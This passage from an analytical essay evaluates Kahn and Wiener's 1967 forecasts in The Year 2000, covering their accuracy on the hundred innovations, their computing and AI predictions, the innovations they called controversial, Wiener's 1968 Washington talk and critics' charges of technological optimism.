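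Albright attributed the success of the computing forecasts to long-running trends toward greater capability and lower cost that were already visible in 1967, and he advised forecasters to look for similar trends today. His advice is sensible, but it would not have been enough in 1967, when economic growth and the rising top speed of vehicles also looked like lasting trends. Donald Schon, another of Bell's contributors, described in Daedalus how forecasters, including Robert Ayres of the Hudson Institute, extended such curves to the year 2000. He objected that when a curve failed, they could always say they had picked the wrong thing to measure. Albright's explanation has the same weakness unless a forecaster can tell beforehand which trends will last.

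The 45 percent score is also hard to evaluate. Muehlhauser pointed out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items, so there is nothing to compare it with. The items vary greatly in difficulty. "New techniques in adult education" was almost certain to come true, while a battery-operated television for under $20 is a precise and risky forecast. Kahn and Wiener could have raised their score by including more easy items.

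In Daedalus, Kahn and Wiener introduced the list as areas where innovation "will almost certainly occur". In the book they used the weaker word "probable", but added that responsible people could argue for a "great likelihood" that each innovation would arrive by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates.

Muehlhauser took this to mean more than that they found the estimates reasonable, because the book next gives a separate list of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. If the hundred were all likelier than that, each had a chance above 83 percent, and at least 83 should have come true.

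The argument assumes that Kahn and Wiener kept the two lists strictly apart, and they may not have. But even if a "great likelihood" meant only 65 percent, they should have expected about 65 successes. Hines's hits and near misses together total 74, still short of 83. For comparison, Muehlhauser noted that when untrained people say they are 90 percent sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question, they are right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

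Kahn and Wiener could also reply that they had forecast some innovation in each area, not the full success of every item. Progress toward artificial organs, for instance, might count even if the organs were not in wide use. But they also wrote that none of the hundred items was merely an obvious minor improvement, which rules out most of this defense.

### Prediction or an aid to thought

Martin reports that Wiener answered people who counted hits and misses by saying that accuracy mattered less than "reducing the role of thoughtlessness" in the choices a society makes. He and Kahn had taken a similar position in 1967, before their forecasts could be checked. They subtitled the book "a framework for speculation" and denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

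Muehlhauser thought the denial applied to the broad pictures of the world, not to the many specific forecasts. This is the most sensible reading, because Kahn and Wiener said plainly that the standard world was improbable but gave no such warning about the hundred innovations. The standard world's failure to appear therefore does not show that they forecast badly.

Iklé's essay in Daedalus can be used to test the defense, because he also thought that many predictions should not be judged by whether they came true. He was most interested in "guiding predictions", which help people decide what to do. He thought a guiding prediction for 2000 should compare the results of different actions and leave out whatever those actions could not affect. It should also cover several possible futures and allow for changes in values, since the people of 2000 would judge the results by their own preferences.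 He warned forecasters against simply projecting their current worries, noting that the commission's agenda was almost identical to President Johnson's "Great Society" program of the year before.

Kahn and Wiener's nine worlds do fairly well on some of these points. The two men thought seriously about values, including a search for "meaning and purpose" among people who no longer had to worry about money. But the variations differ in what happens to communism, Europe or Japan, not in what any government decides to do. In the civil defense study, Wiener and his colleagues had asked which shelters or evacuation plans would work in each scenario. In The Year 2000, he and Kahn mostly left the testing of policies to others. They admitted in the book that they had emphasized "problems, not solutions", and hoped it would provide a context for studies of the next five to ten years, which could influence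 policy.

Most of the hundred innovations do worse by Iklé's standard. He complained that much current writing about the future consisted of random predictions that were interesting to read but made no difference to what anyone would do. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they included the last fifty items because they were interesting and to show how easily one could make such a list. In Iklé's terms, that is closer to entertainment than to guidance. The exception is a group of 25 innovations that governments might want to restrain, which raises policy questions.

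Iklé thought accuracy mattered when people use a forecast to make decisions. Moynihan had described such a use at the October 1965 meeting. He said the Democrats' 1960 platform was merely a list of ideas, but in 1964 the drafters worked from economic projections that left about $5.5 billion a year for new programs. Anyone who used Kahn and Wiener's best estimate for 2000 in this way would have planned for an economy almost twice as large as the real one.

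It is hard to tell whether the book reduced thoughtlessness. Iklé would have called a forecast good if the people it guided fared better than they would have under some other forecast. He admitted that this is usually impossible to check, because nobody sees the results of choices people did not make. The best direct evidence of the book's usefulness is Marty's recollection that it helped him frame his writing on a couple of subjects for decades, starting with a reply to the sociologist Robert Bellah at a 1969 conference in Rome. But he used it to think about religion and secular culture, not to choose between policies.

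## Views on computers and the dangers of technology

Kahn and Wiener forecast computers better than anything else on their list of a hundred innovations. They also thought governments might do well to hold back some uses of computers. They named four dangers, none of which involved a machine acting against human wishes: loss of privacy, too much power over individuals, fragile central systems, and decisions that nobody could be trusted to make.

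### Computers at home and at work

In 1967 most computers were large machines belonging to companies, universities or government agencies. Engineers had recently developed time-sharing, which let many people use one machine from separate terminals. In Daedalus, Kahn and Wiener expected homes and businesses to buy metered time on shared computers. They also expected automatic real-time banking and credit, automated grocery stores, lessons at home by video and computer, and personal pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones".

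Kahn and Wiener also listed a home computer that would run the household and communicate with the outside world. They therefore allowed for both owning a computer and renting part of someone else's. Bell made a more definite forecast, that the country would probably get a national computer utility, with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices connected to giant central computers. Kahn and Wiener's forecast held up better, partly because it was less specific. By 2000 hundreds of millions of people were using the internet, mostly from personal computers, and no single utility ran it.

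Kahn and Wiener also listed the general use of "automation and cybernation" in management and production. Cybernation meant using computers to control automated processes, and they expected it to raise productivity significantly. Many people feared that it would also destroy jobs. Moynihan told the commission's October 1965 meeting that this fear had spread during the high unemployment of 1961, although government statisticians found no sign in their productivity figures that automation would eliminate jobs wholesale. He thought events had proved the statisticians right. Kahn and Wiener did not forecast mass unemployment in their article, but they mentioned workers displaced by automation as a problem that great cities already shared.

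### Machine intelligence

Item 76 covered the use of computers for intellectual and professional help, such as translation, teaching, medical diagnosis, crime detection and design. Kahn and Wiener added that a computer might serve "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator".

In The Year 2000, Wiener and Herman Kahn measured a computer's performance by dividing the size of its memory by the time it took to do one addition. This figure had been growing about tenfold every two or three years. Thirty-three more years at that rate would multiply it by between a hundred billion and ten quadrillion. Even if growth slowed a good deal, they thought there was room for performance to improve by a factor of between a hundred thousand and ten billion. They expected better programming and a better understanding of the problems to add to this.

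In *The Year 2000*, Wiener and Herman Kahn concluded that by 2000 computers would probably match or surpass people in some of the most human-like intellectual abilities, perhaps including some aesthetic and creative ones. They doubted the common claim that a computer can create only what its designer put into it. But they said that computers were not certain to gain these abilities and that nobody knew what inherent limits computers had. They wrote that if computers proved unable to match people in some respects, that would be one of the century's most important discoveries.

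They were also more cautious about "true" artificial intelligence, which they listed among their "less likely" possibilities. They gave it odds that Muehlhauser interprets as a 17 to 83 percent chance. The two forecasts are compatible, since a computer could surpass people at some intellectual tasks without having general intelligence.

The hardware forecast was good. The fastest computer of the mid-1960s, the Control Data 6600, could do about three million arithmetic operations a second. IBM's ASCI White, the fastest at the end of 2000, had a peak speed of about twelve trillion operations a second, about four million times as fast. Memory had grown by a similar factor. Kahn and Wiener's measure of performance in effect multiplies speed by memory, so it had increased more than ten trillion times, which was within the range they forecast if growth did not slow.

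It was less clear that better performance would make computers intelligent. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, a Fortune article, Burck (1964) described one obstacle. People constantly recognize patterns, such as a face or a spoken word, without being able to say how they do it. A researcher who wanted a machine to do the same had to specify the method, and even a machine a million times faster would not help someone who didn't know what to tell it.

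In 2000 this looked like a serious gap in Kahn and Wiener's reasoning. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but none came close to being a general intellectual collaborator. Researchers later got around the obstacle mostly by training large networks on examples instead of writing out the rules, which took enormous computing power. By 2026 general-purpose AI models could do the intellectual work listed in item 76 and served many people as general collaborators. Kahn and Wiener's date was a couple of decades too early, but they correctly expected more computing power to matter so much.

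### The controversial innovations

Kahn and Wiener set aside items 26 to 50 as "clearly controversial", because many people would argue that governments should restrain or discourage them. They gave their reasons for the group as a whole, without saying which reason applied to which item. The table shows a plausible matching.

| Danger named by Kahn and Wiener | Innovations that seem to fit it |
|---|---|
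| Faster spread of nuclear weapons | Nuclear power reactors; nuclear explosives for mining |
| Loss of privacy | Linked personal and business records; new surveillance techniques |
| Excessive government or private power over individuals | More reliable propaganda; electronic stimulation of the brain; drugs that control mood and personality |
| Fragile and deceptive centralization | Linked records; automated management |
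| Inherently dangerous new abilities | Cheap or excessively destructive weapons |
| Change too violent for smooth adjustment | Automated management; much longer lives |
| Unavoidable decisions too complex to trust to anyone | Control of weather; genetic control of a person's "basic constitution" |

Some of these dangers come from misuse, as when an official uses linked records to watch people. Others could arise even when everyone means well. If a business or government depends on one central system, a breakdown or false entry can cause damage throughout the organization at once. If people learned to steer hurricanes, leaving one alone would also be a decision, with consequences for the coast it hit.

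Kahn and Wiener also included changes to the whole environment in this group, such as rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Revelle had raised this at the October 1965 meeting. According to the transcript in Daedalus, he expected about 25 percent more carbon dioxide in 2000 than in 1900, which is close to what happened. He thought the resulting warming could be from a few tenths of a degree to three or four degrees, because scientists did not fully understand the climate.

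Kahn and Wiener do not include machines with aims of their own among their reasons for concern. Automated management comes closest, but it fits their worries about fragile systems and sudden change even if computers do as they are told. They could have discussed the possibility, since Fortune had raised the question of computers outwitting people in a headline three years earlier.

Kahn and Wiener left an intellectual collaborator out of the controversial group, but that does not mean they thought it was safe. It was one of the last fifty items, which they evidently had not checked for danger, since those also include "very simple methods for lethal biological and chemical warfare" and the use of surveillance in place of prisons. They noted that a few people would object even to some of the first 25, their clearest examples of progress. Lasers, for instance, might make missile defense work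 and so speed up the arms race.

Kahn and Wiener said little about how a government should restrain technology. Bell's summary of the 1965 meeting listed forestalling undesirable developments among the commission's purposes, but he did not describe how to do this either. In passages from The Year 2000 that Muehlhauser quotes, Kahn and Wiener recommended building flexibility into systems and programs so that policymakers could cope with whatever happened. They also thought governments could usefully plan against pollution much further ahead than they could plan foreign policy, because large, slow trends are easier to project than sequences of unique events. This advice is sensible for pollution but less helpful for a new weapon or surveillance technique, which may spread before anyone sees a trend.

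### Wiener's talk in Washington

Wiener gave a talk to a Democratic women's club in March 1968. Ghosts of DC's retelling of it shows which dangers he emphasized when speaking alone.

He began with the war in Vietnam. He thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to enter it, whatever weapons the United States used, and expected coups, civil wars and tribal conflicts to continue around the world however the war ended. One reason he gave was the growing gap in wealth between industrialized and developing countries, which he expected Communists to exploit. He said Indonesia, at its current rate, would need six centuries to improve its living standards as much as the United States had since its industrial revolution. Indonesia's economy then grew quickly for most of the next thirty years, so that rate was a poor basis for a projection.

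He then turned to the problems that progress would bring to the United States and Western Europe:

- Organized criminals or a "psychopathic intellectual" might use a nuclear bomb on a city.
- People would lose privacy as computers collected and distributed information at a central facility, such as the proposed National Data Center.
- Pollution would get worse. He mentioned the wreck of the tanker Torrey Canyon off Cornwall, an oil spill at San Juan in Puerto Rico, and a Japanese plan for a tanker of 500,000 tons.
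- Traffic in very large urban regions would become so heavy that people would work at home by facsimile, and would have to file something like a flight plan before traveling.
- Surgeons might transplant brains, and someone would have to decide whether the owner was a real person with the right to vote.

Most of this follows from the 1967 list, which included linked records, home facsimile and more organ transplants. The nuclear example goes further, because Kahn and Wiener had written in Daedalus of nuclear proliferation and of cheap, widely available weapons without saying who might get them. In Washington, Wiener talked about criminals and a lone individual, whom the threat of retaliation might not deter. His earlier work on nuclear war had dealt almost entirely with governments.

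On privacy, the written list was the better forecast. The government never built the National Data Center, a proposed central store of federal statistical records. Item 29 had covered centralization "or automatic interconnection" of personal and business information, and interconnection turned out to matter more. Companies and agencies kept separate databases and exchanged or combined the records, so the risk to privacy remained even without a central facility.

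Wiener was right that many people would work at home, but he presented it as a result of unbearable traffic. It became common mainly because the technology improved and then because of a pandemic. The question about brain transplants was topical because surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant three months earlier. It is also a good example of how a new technique might force a society to make a decision without an agreed way of making it.

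Wiener's later views on technology and economic growth are much harder to establish. The Hudson Institute's page on him lists only work with Kahn. He was an editor at Technology in Society for many years, which shows that the subject continued to interest him, but he did not necessarily agree with what the journal published.

### Did they trust technology too much?

Some futurists of the 1960s were extremely hopeful. Time's *The Futurists* quoted Emmanuel Mesthene, who directed a Harvard program on technology and society, as saying that man "might now aspire to bliss", and suggested that this might be "a rather naive form of hubris". That criticism would be unfair to Wiener, whose talk in Washington was largely a list of things that could go wrong. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's article on the forecasting boom said that *The Year 2000* "speculates on triumph and tragedy alike".

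The media theorist Marshall McLuhan objected for a different reason. In *Take Today*, McLuhan and Nevitt (1972) wrote that Kahn and Wiener's "merely quantitative projections" had "no human content whatever", and thought it a bad sign that anyone took such planners seriously. This description is wrong about the work as a whole, since the first of the thirteen trends is about culture and values. The commission that asked for the forecast also wanted something close to the "creative social dialogue" that McLuhan and Nevitt called for, and it published essays by the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson in the same issue of Daedalus. McLuhan was no more reliable about technology himself. Bell noted in that issue that McLuhan had predicted hovercraft would replace the wheel and the highway by 2000.

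But the complaint does apply to the hundred innovations. Kahn and Wiener claimed that each was important enough to make a significant change by itself, and their examples included the widespread use of paper clothes. They rarely explained what the change would be or whom it would affect. Bell had warned in his introduction against "breezy" claims that gadgets would transform people's lives. Kahn and Wiener also observed, at the start of their article, that people who work directly with technology often overestimate its social consequences and become too optimistic or too pessimistic, but they did not apply this caution consistently to their own list.

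Critics also accused the Hudson Institute of technological optimism in the 1970s debate over limits to growth. *Limits to the Growth Debate*, an article in *Resources*, described the institute's 1976 book, *The Next 200 Years*, as inspired about equally by the institute's vision of technological optimism and by hostility to the limits-to-growth school. It nevertheless agreed that there were no global physical limits to economic growth in the foreseeable future. Kahn, Brown and Martel wrote the book without Wiener, so it is not evidence of his views.

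Paul Ylvisaker, a member of the commission, raised a better objection at its October 1965 meeting. He pointed out that the group was taking accelerating change for granted and even helping it along, and asked whether they should test their model by considering how to slow Americans down. None of Kahn and Wiener's eight variations described a country that had decided to slow technology down, so readers could not see what such a country would give up or whether restraint would work.
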